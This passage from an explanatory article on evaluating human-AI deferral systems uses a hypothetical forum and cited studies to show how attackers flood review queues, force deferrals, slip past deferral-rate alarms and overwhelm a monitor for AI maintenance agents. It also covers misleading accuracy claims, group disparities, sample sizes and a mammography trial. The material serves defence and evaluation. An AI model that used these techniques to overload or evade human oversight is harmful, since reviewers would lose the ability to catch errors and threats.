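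| Changes of up to 0.02 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| Changes of up to 0.04 | 100% | 9.8% |

A larger neighbourhood makes confident errors harder to cause but deferrals easier to force. Suppose attackers can replace up to four characters in a message, and it takes three replacements to make the model mislabel a particular message. If the forum defers every message whose prediction two further replacements could change, attackers cannot get this message through with the wrong label, because even after four replacements, undoing two restores the correct label. But they can force a deferral by replacing a single character. If the forum checks only one further replacement, forcing a deferral takes two replaced characters, but a version with four may pass the check with the wrong label.

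Chen and colleagues prove the general form of this trade-off for two labels. If the check covers a distance of δε, then R(α) is no higher than the original classifier's robust error at the larger of these two distances:

(α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε

The first distance comes from forced deferrals and grows with δ, while the second comes from confident errors and shrinks as δ grows. If forced deferrals carry no penalty (α = 0), the best choice is δ = 1/2, which gives ε/2, half the original distance, as in Tramèr's theorem.

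The check is much less effective against large changes. With changes of up to 0.3, robust accuracy on digits was 96.1% when rejections of altered images did not count as errors, and at most 12.3% when every rejection counted as an error. An attacker could therefore have forced deferrals on most of the images.

An attacker who wants to fill the queue has no reason to keep changes to a message small. A moderator spends as long on a heavily altered message as on a slightly altered one, and a message written from scratch has no original to compare it with. Chen and colleagues' penalty reflects how avoidable a deferral was, but the harm a deferral does depends mainly on how many other inputs are waiting.

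The classifier in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) uses an error-correcting code to repair some mistakes caused by slightly altered inputs, and it can still reject inputs. Repairing mistakes reduces the extra processing that rejections require, but this approach is also suitable only where users can tolerate a few wrong answers.

### A monitor that deferred almost everything

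Limiting how often a system defers in normal operation does not protect it against this attack. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The system estimates from sensor readings how much longer a machine will run. A machine's remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall faster than the machine is used, so the monitor defers to a human planner if the estimate departs too far from the machine's recent history.

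The operator sets a limit on the average share of decisions that the monitor defers when nobody is attacking. With a limit of 5%, the monitor deferred 2.7% of decisions in tests on simulated aircraft engines. When Arunkumar and colleagues altered the sensor readings to push the monitor's score as high as possible, the monitor deferred 96%. The limit comes from conformal risk control, so it does not hold for altered readings.

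The agent took no wrong action during this attack, but it did almost no work. If a planner's review costs $45, as Arunkumar and colleagues assume, the attack costs about $43 per decision in labour alone. They point out that a monitor that silently blocked decisions would avoid this cost, but operators couldn't use it because uncertain decisions still have to be handled.

### When the queue exceeds capacity

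With threshold A, the forum's moderators receive 10,500 of the 100,000 daily messages. If each moderator reads 500 a day, the forum needs 21 of them. If an attacker adds 10,000 harmless but ambiguous messages a day and the system defers them all, the queue grows to 20,500 messages and the forum needs 41 moderators.

If the forum still has 21, they can read only 51% of the queue. The identity for system reliability assumed that someone reviews every deferred input. With limited staff it becomes

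R = c·a + (1 − c)·[v·h + (1 − v)·w]

where v is the share of deferred inputs that reviewers read in time, and w is the share of unread inputs that end in a correct decision anyway. The value of w depends on the overflow rule, which determines what happens to messages that nobody has read.

The next table compares overflow rules at the end of the first day. It assumes that moderators pick messages at random and that the model predicts "leave up" for every deferred message. "Threats" are the 1,000 attacked messages in the original traffic.

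| Overflow rule | Threats still visible | Ordinary messages hidden unread |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (41 moderators) | 460 | 0 |
| Unread messages stay up | 723 | 0 |
| Unread messages stay hidden | 431 | 4,829 |

If unread messages stay up, 263 more threats remain visible than with a full staff, and reliability on threats falls from 54% to about 28%. The attacker does this with harmless messages and doesn't require the model or the moderators to misjudge any of them. If unread messages stay hidden, slightly fewer threats remain visible than before, but 4,829 ordinary messages are hidden too, so an attacker who wants to silence other users would prefer this rule.

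On the first day, leaving messages in the queue has the same result as accepting them if they are visible while they wait, or blocking them if they are hidden. The result changes only when a moderator reviews them, but the backlog grows by 10,000 messages a day, so after five days it amounts to almost five days' work. The backlog remains after the attack ends because the normal 10,500 messages a day take up all of the moderators' time.

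The moderators could instead read every message, spending about half the usual time on each. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found in a simulation that escalating more of an AI agent's actions lowered safety once reviewers were overloaded. The simulation used assumptions about how reviewers tire, rather than measurements.

### Limiting the damage

A rate limit makes it harder for an attacker to fill the queue. If the 10,000 messages come from 100 accounts and the forum reviews at most five deferred messages per account each day, only 500 reach the moderators, and one more moderator can handle them. To get all 10,000 into the queue in one day, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts.

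The forum should hold messages above the limit rather than accept them. Otherwise an attacker could use up the limit with five ambiguous messages and then post threats that no moderator would see. The limit also affects busy, legitimate users, since someone who posts 80 ordinary messages a day can expect about eight deferrals. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest a limit for each machine but did not test it. A limit there could stop people from reviewing decisions about a machine that is under attack and may be close to failure.

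Reviewing the most harmful messages first would help more, if the forum could identify them. If moderators read all 600 deferred threats before anything else, reliability on threats would stay at 54% despite the flood. But an attacker can make the harmless messages look dangerous, which moves them to the front. Ordering messages by how many people have already seen them may work better, because that number is harder to manipulate than the model's estimate of harm. Moderators can also spend a fixed part of their time on randomly chosen messages, so that an attacker can't be sure a particular message will go unread.

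The system could also defer fewer messages when the queue is long. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation as a queue in which the chance of finishing a review depends on the type of post and the number of reviewers available at the time. According to the paper, platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts go to people. A threshold that responds to congestion suits ordinary busy periods, but an attacker can manipulate it by flooding the queue, which makes the system accept messages that it would otherwise defer.

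Spare capacity mainly helps the forum recover after an attack. With 25 moderators, a one-day flood of 10,000 messages leaves 8,000 unread, which they clear over the next four days. The forum needs some spare capacity even without an attacker, since moderators can't save unused hours from a quiet day for a busy one. But staffing for the worst case is a poor strategy, because the forum would need 20 more moderators to review all 10,000 messages the same day, and a script can post that many at almost no cost.

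An alarm on the deferral rate would easily detect this flood, because the share of inputs sent to review rises from 10.5% to 18.6%. Arunkumar and colleagues say the same of their own attack, which is much more noticeable than one that quietly changes decisions. They propose a statistical test for unusual deferral rates but have not evaluated it. An alarm for each source has to allow for normal differences between sources. In their tests without an attack, the monitor deferred 2.3% of decisions for the average engine, but 7.6% or more for about one engine in ten.

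An attacker can avoid a sudden jump by adding a few more messages each day. If the operators update the alarm's baseline from recent traffic, the baseline will rise along with the attack, so they should also compare the rate with an older period. A news event can also make many messages ambiguous at once, so someone has to look at a sample before the forum treats the alarm as a sign of an attack.

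None of these measures guarantees that moderators will read everything, so operators still need a default for unread messages. Ideally the default is easy to reverse. For example, the system could show a message to only a few people until a moderator reads it. Some systems have no safe default. A hospital can't safely record an unread X-ray as healthy or as cancerous, and waiting may harm the patient too.

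Whether the forum should hide unread messages or leave them up depends on how much worse a visible threat is than a hidden ordinary message. The unread messages from its original traffic include 16.5 ordinary messages for every threat. If nearly all of the ordinary ones are harmless, hiding unread messages does less harm only if a visible threat is more than about 16.5 times as bad as a hidden ordinary message. The ratio used earlier was ten, so the forum should leave them up. It can still hide some groups of messages until a moderator reads them. If one in five unread messages from new accounts is a threat, that group has only four ordinary messages for each threat, so hiding it does less harm.

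## Checking a claim about the whole system

Suppose the forum's operators use threshold A and announce that their system is "99.5% accurate when confident, and people handle the rest, so the system is human-level". The model is right on 99.5% of the ordinary messages it accepts, and moderators do decide the ones it defers. But the system isn't human-level on attacks, because it is right on only 54% of them, while people working without the model would be right on 90%.

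### Accuracy on the confident subset

The 99.5% leaves out all 1,000 attacks and the 9,900 ordinary messages that the model defers each day. Including them changes the figure as follows.

| What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary messages that the model accepts | 99.5% |
| All ordinary messages, with every deferred one counted as correct | 99.55% |
| All ordinary messages, with the moderators' errors included | 99.25% |
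| All messages, attacks included | 98.8% |
| Attacks only | 54% |

Someone who takes 99.5% for the accuracy of the whole system would expect about 500 errors in 100,000 messages. The system makes about 1,203.

Counting every deferred message as correct raises the figure, so a system that deferred everything would score 100%. Counting this way also exaggerates the benefit of a stricter threshold. When the forum moves from threshold A to B, the model's own errors fall by two thirds, from about 846 a day to 289. With the moderators' errors included, the total falls by only about 15%, from 1,203 to 1,027.

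An operator can make this mistake by accident. Muric and Minton's framework assumes perfect reviewers, so an operator who uses it to choose thresholds and then quotes its predicted accuracy is in effect claiming that the moderators never err.

### The threshold and the comparison

The 99.5% may also be too high because the operators chose the best of several versions using the same messages they measured it on. Suppose they try ten versions of the system on the same 1,000 messages, and each version accepts 900 of them, with a true accuracy of 99.2% on the messages it accepts. A version will appear to be at least 99.5% accurate if it makes four errors or fewer, which happens about 15% of the time. If the versions made their errors independently, at least one of the ten would appear that accurate about 81% of the time. Ten thresholds applied to a single model share most of their errors, so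 choosing the best of them inflates the result less, but still inflates it.

A threshold that passes a test on a fresh sample can behave differently on live inputs. Yun and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images. Without any attack, it flagged 78.78% of pixelated images and 35% of images with random noise. Resetting the threshold on images of each kind returned the rates to about 5%. A forum that promised to send 10% of ordinary messages to its moderators could miss that figure just as badly if people began to write differently.

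A claim that the model is "human-level" should rest on comparing it with people on the same messages. The operators might instead compare the model's 99.5% on the ordinary messages it accepts with the moderators' 97% on the ones it defers. This overstates the model's advantage, because the messages it accepts are the ones that are easy for it. People working alone are right on 98% of all ordinary messages. If they make 297 errors on the deferred ones, as they do with threshold A, they would be right on about 98.1% of the accepted ones. The model's advantage on the same messages is therefore 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.5. In another system, the accepted inputs could be so easy that people would do better on them than the model.

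Palomba and colleagues criticise research on deferring systems for a similar reason. Studies usually report the combined accuracy of the people and the model, but good accuracy doesn't show that deferral caused it, because the model alone might have done equally well.

### Groups hidden by an average

An average can also hide a high error rate on one group of ordinary messages. Suppose 5% of the ordinary messages that the model accepts are in a regional dialect, and the model is right on 95% of these. It would make about 223 errors a day on them, half of its errors on accepted ordinary messages. It would be right on 99.7% of the others, so the average would still be 99.5%. An attacker who noticed this could write threats in the dialect instead of disguising letters.

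Raising the threshold may not help such a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In one of them, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition doctors may not have found yet.

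Jones and colleagues raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the accepted inputs in each group. Average accuracy rose in all five collections, but the results for the least accurate group varied:

- In MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related, accuracy in this group rose from 65% to 75% when the model accepted half of all inputs. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.
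- In CelebA, where the model identifies hair colour in photographs, accuracy in this group fell as the threshold rose.
- In the other three collections, including the X-rays, it rose over some ranges of the threshold and fell over others.

To explain the differences, they give each prediction a margin. This is the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and the same number with a minus sign if it is wrong. Confidence is on a scale that starts at zero, where the model is completely unsure. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ, so the accuracy of the remaining predictions is

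P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 1, the model is right on 84% of the group without a threshold and on 96% of what remains with τ = 1. If it is centred on −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because the threshold removes a larger proportion of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if the model is right on at least half of the group without one, and falls otherwise.

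They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real models were less accurate on the worst group, so their confidence scores increased the disparity.

One remedy is to train the model to reduce its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. Raising the threshold consistently improved the worst group's accuracy in models trained this way. The training requires knowing each example's group, and a forum may not know which of its past messages are in the dialect.

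Jones and colleagues measured only the accepted inputs and left the effects of unequal abstention to later work. In a deferring system, moderators who know the dialect could correct much of the disparity if the model deferred enough messages in that dialect. An evaluator can check whether this happens by calculating coverage, accuracy on accepted inputs and reviewer accuracy separately for each group.

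### Multiplying separate rates

Operators sometimes test the parts of a system separately and multiply the results. Yun and colleagues' figures show how far off this can be. They paired their detector with three adversarially trained classifiers and attacked each pair. The most robust classifier labelled 55.88% of the attacked images correctly, and the detector flagged 73.03%. If the two failed independently, both would fail on

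(1 − 0.5588) × (1 − 0.7303) = 0.119

of the attacked images, and the pair would resist the attack on 88.10%. The measured figure was 83.08%. Confident errors therefore made up 16.9% of attacked images instead of 11.9%, or about 42% more than the multiplication predicts.

The published figures are enough to work out why. In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Classifier right | Detector flags | Resisted, if independent | Resisted, measured | Flagged when classifier is right | Flagged when classifier is wrong |
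|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 88.10% | 83.08% | 82% | 62% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 68.34% | 74.57% | 15% | 71% |
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 74.03% | 77.44% | 22% | 76% |

With the most robust classifier, the detector mostly flagged images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. With the other two, it mostly flagged images that had fooled the classifier, so both pairs did better than their estimates. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from the separate rates, because they give only a range for the share of attacks a pair resists. That share is at least the higher of the two rates and at most their sum, so the true figure for the most robust classifier could have been anywhere from 73% to 100%.

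These figures count every flagged image as a success. Of the images in the first row, 73.03% were flagged and 10.05% were both accepted and correct. If people classified the flagged images with 90% accuracy, the whole system would be right on about 76% of attacked images, below the measured 83%.

An evaluator can multiply two rates when the second applies only to the cases that the first counts. The identity for system reliability correctly multiplies coverage by accuracy because it uses accuracy on accepted inputs. An evaluator can likewise calculate the rate of confident errors by multiplying the share of attacks that the model gets wrong by the share of those errors that the system accepts.

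A correct lower bound on overall accuracy can still be a poor guide to choosing a threshold. For operators who don't know what share of inputs are attacked, Yun and colleagues suggest the threshold that gives the highest product of accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones. They prove that overall accuracy can't be lower than this product. But overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't be lower than the smaller one either, which is a tighter bound. In a test with a simple attack, the two accuracies were 88.53% and 91.54% when the detector flagged 5% of ordinary images, and 84.60% and 97.26% when it flagged 10%. The second threshold has the higher product (82.28% against 81.04%), but it guarantees an overall accuracy of only 84.6% at any share of that attack, while the first guarantees at least 88.5%.

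Separate scores for people and models don't determine how well they will work together either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians made every decision, so the trial did not test deferral, but the model's score would have been a poor guide to how well physicians did with its help.

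### How many cases a claim about rare errors needs

A test in which a system makes no errors does not show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeed, the operators need about 3,000 attacks without a success. If one attack succeeds, the bound is about 4.7/n and they need about 4,700 attacks.

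Planning for exactly 3,000 attacks would be a mistake, because a good system would usually fail the test. If the true success rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, the chance that none of the 3,000 attacks succeeds is only about 22%. With 20,000 attacks, the operators could allow up to 12 successes and still support the claim, and the same system would pass about four times in five.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the operators write 30 threats and make 100 variants of each by swapping letters. If the variants of a threat all succeed or all fail, the test has 30 independent cases instead of 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10%.

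Even a large and varied test covers only attacks like the ones in the sample. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to others. The operators would learn nothing about threats written as jokes from three thousand failed attempts to disguise letters. When the attacks are small changes to known inputs, the operators can also apply Tramèr's check and ask whether the result would imply a classifier far better than any known one.

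### Evidence from the live system

Operators audit accepted inputs to look for the errors that reviewers never see. They draw a random sample of the messages the system accepted and ask people to decide them again. These auditors should not know the model's decision or that the system was confident, so the operators can mix in some deferred messages.

A sample of 1,000 accepted messages from threshold A would contain about nine errors, four or five of them attacks. Auditors make mistakes too, so they would have trouble finding these errors. A moderator who audits the sample and is wrong on 2% of ordinary messages would disagree with the model on about 20 messages that it had classified correctly, more than twice the number of real errors. A panel therefore has to settle every disagreement. It should also check some of the messages on which the auditor and the model agree, in case both are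 wrong.

Nine errors in 1,000 messages give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.7% for the error rate, which is enough to question a claim of 99.5% accuracy but not to refute it. The number of attacks is even less certain. The operators would have to audit about 22,000 messages to find 100 accepted attacks. The audit is still worth doing because it can find attacks that the test team didn't think of. The operators can also combine its results with a count of the attacks in the review queue to estimate what share of live messages are attacks.

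Seeded attacks give a more precise figure for R_att with less effort. Earlier, the forum placed test threats directly in the review queue to measure its moderators. To test the whole system, it has to post them as ordinary messages, so that they go through the model and the threshold as well as the queue. If the operators post 300 attacks with threshold A, the model should accept about 120 and defer 180, and the moderators should catch about 162 of those, for a reliability on attacks of 54%, give or take about six percentage points. The operators also learn at which stage each missed attack got through, including any that were still waiting in the queue when a moderator should have read them. They can make the seeded threats visible only to test accounts, so that no user sees a threat that gets through.

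Neither method measures the human baseline. To measure it, the operators need to have moderators decide a randomly chosen share of messages without the model. The same panel then judges these decisions and the hybrid system's decisions without knowing which are which. Palomba and colleagues call randomised experiments of this kind the gold standard for inferring average causal effects.

With 5,000 messages in each arm, the forum could estimate the overall difference between the system and people to within about half a percentage point. But each arm would contain only about 50 attacks, enough to reveal a gap of 36 points but far too few to test a margin of two points. The operators should therefore post the seeded attacks to both arms.

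The moderators in the human arm may have become less skilled since the system was introduced. Sánchez describes a study of doctors looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. But if moderators lose skill, the baseline falls and the system can match it without having improved. Measuring moderators before the system goes into use avoids this problem.

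### A trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial compared a whole human-machine system with normal practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups and excluded 19 from the analysis.

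In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the other group, an AI model first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. At least one radiologist read every examination, so this system had no accepted inputs in the sense used for the forum. The trial tested whether a model can decide which examinations need a second reader, not whether it can act alone.

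Sánchez gives these results:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Interval cancers are the cancers that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues define them as primary breast cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years after the last scheduled one, that screening had not detected. Counting them does the same job as the forum's audit of accepted messages, with later diagnoses in place of auditors. Without them, nobody could have calculated the sensitivity, which is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

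6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Even a trial of this size leaves considerable uncertainty about rare errors. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's conclusion was therefore that the AI-supported system was not inferior on this measure, which is a weaker claim than saying it was better. The increase in sensitivity, however, was statistically significant.

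The MASAI trial's result also comes from only one version of the AI model, 1.7. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian examinations, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both. An update would therefore change which women get a second reader, and a hospital could not assume that the trial's figures still applied.

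MASAI included no attacks. If someone removed the signs of cancer from an image, as Zhou and colleagues did with their networks, the image might get a low score and only one reader. The trial did not measure how often such an attack would succeed. As Sánchez points out, it also did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The forum can copy the trial's random assignment, comparison with existing practice and search for missed cases, but it would have to add attacks to both groups.

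### What a report should state

Owotogbe and colleagues say that a robustness claim has to state what is being assessed, what behaviour is acceptable and under what conditions the system must maintain that behaviour. They derived 43 requirements for audits from 74 publications and added one after surveying 128 practitioners, most of whom agreed with the list. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the requirements work better.

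For the forum, a claim that meets this standard could read: "With threshold A, the system is right on 99.25% of ordinary messages, compared with 98% for our moderators alone, and on 54% of the attacks we tested, compared with 90%. Moderators read 10% of ordinary messages and 60% of attacks." To let readers check such a claim, a report on a deferring system should state:

- the version of the model, the deferral rule, the threshold, and what happens to inputs that nobody reads in time
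- where the test inputs came from, when the evaluators collected them, and who or what supplied the correct answers
- which sample the evaluators used to choose the threshold and which separate sample they used to test it
- the share of ordinary inputs and the share of attacked inputs that go to people
- confident errors as a share of accepted inputs and as a share of all inputs, for ordinary and attacked inputs separately
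- the reviewers' accuracy on the inputs they actually receive, their time limits, whether they see the model's answer, and whether the figure is measured or assumed
- who supplied the human baseline, and whether they decided the same inputs under the same conditions
- system reliability and the human baseline for ordinary and attacked inputs, with confidence bounds and the margins that the evaluators chose beforehand
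- what the attackers knew, what they could change, how hard they searched, and how many independent attacks they tried
- how easily an attacker can force deferrals, and how many inputs the reviewers can handle in a day
- results for each group of users or inputs on which the model might do worse
- the attack shares over which the claim holds, and the changes to the model, the reviewers or the inputs that would require a new test
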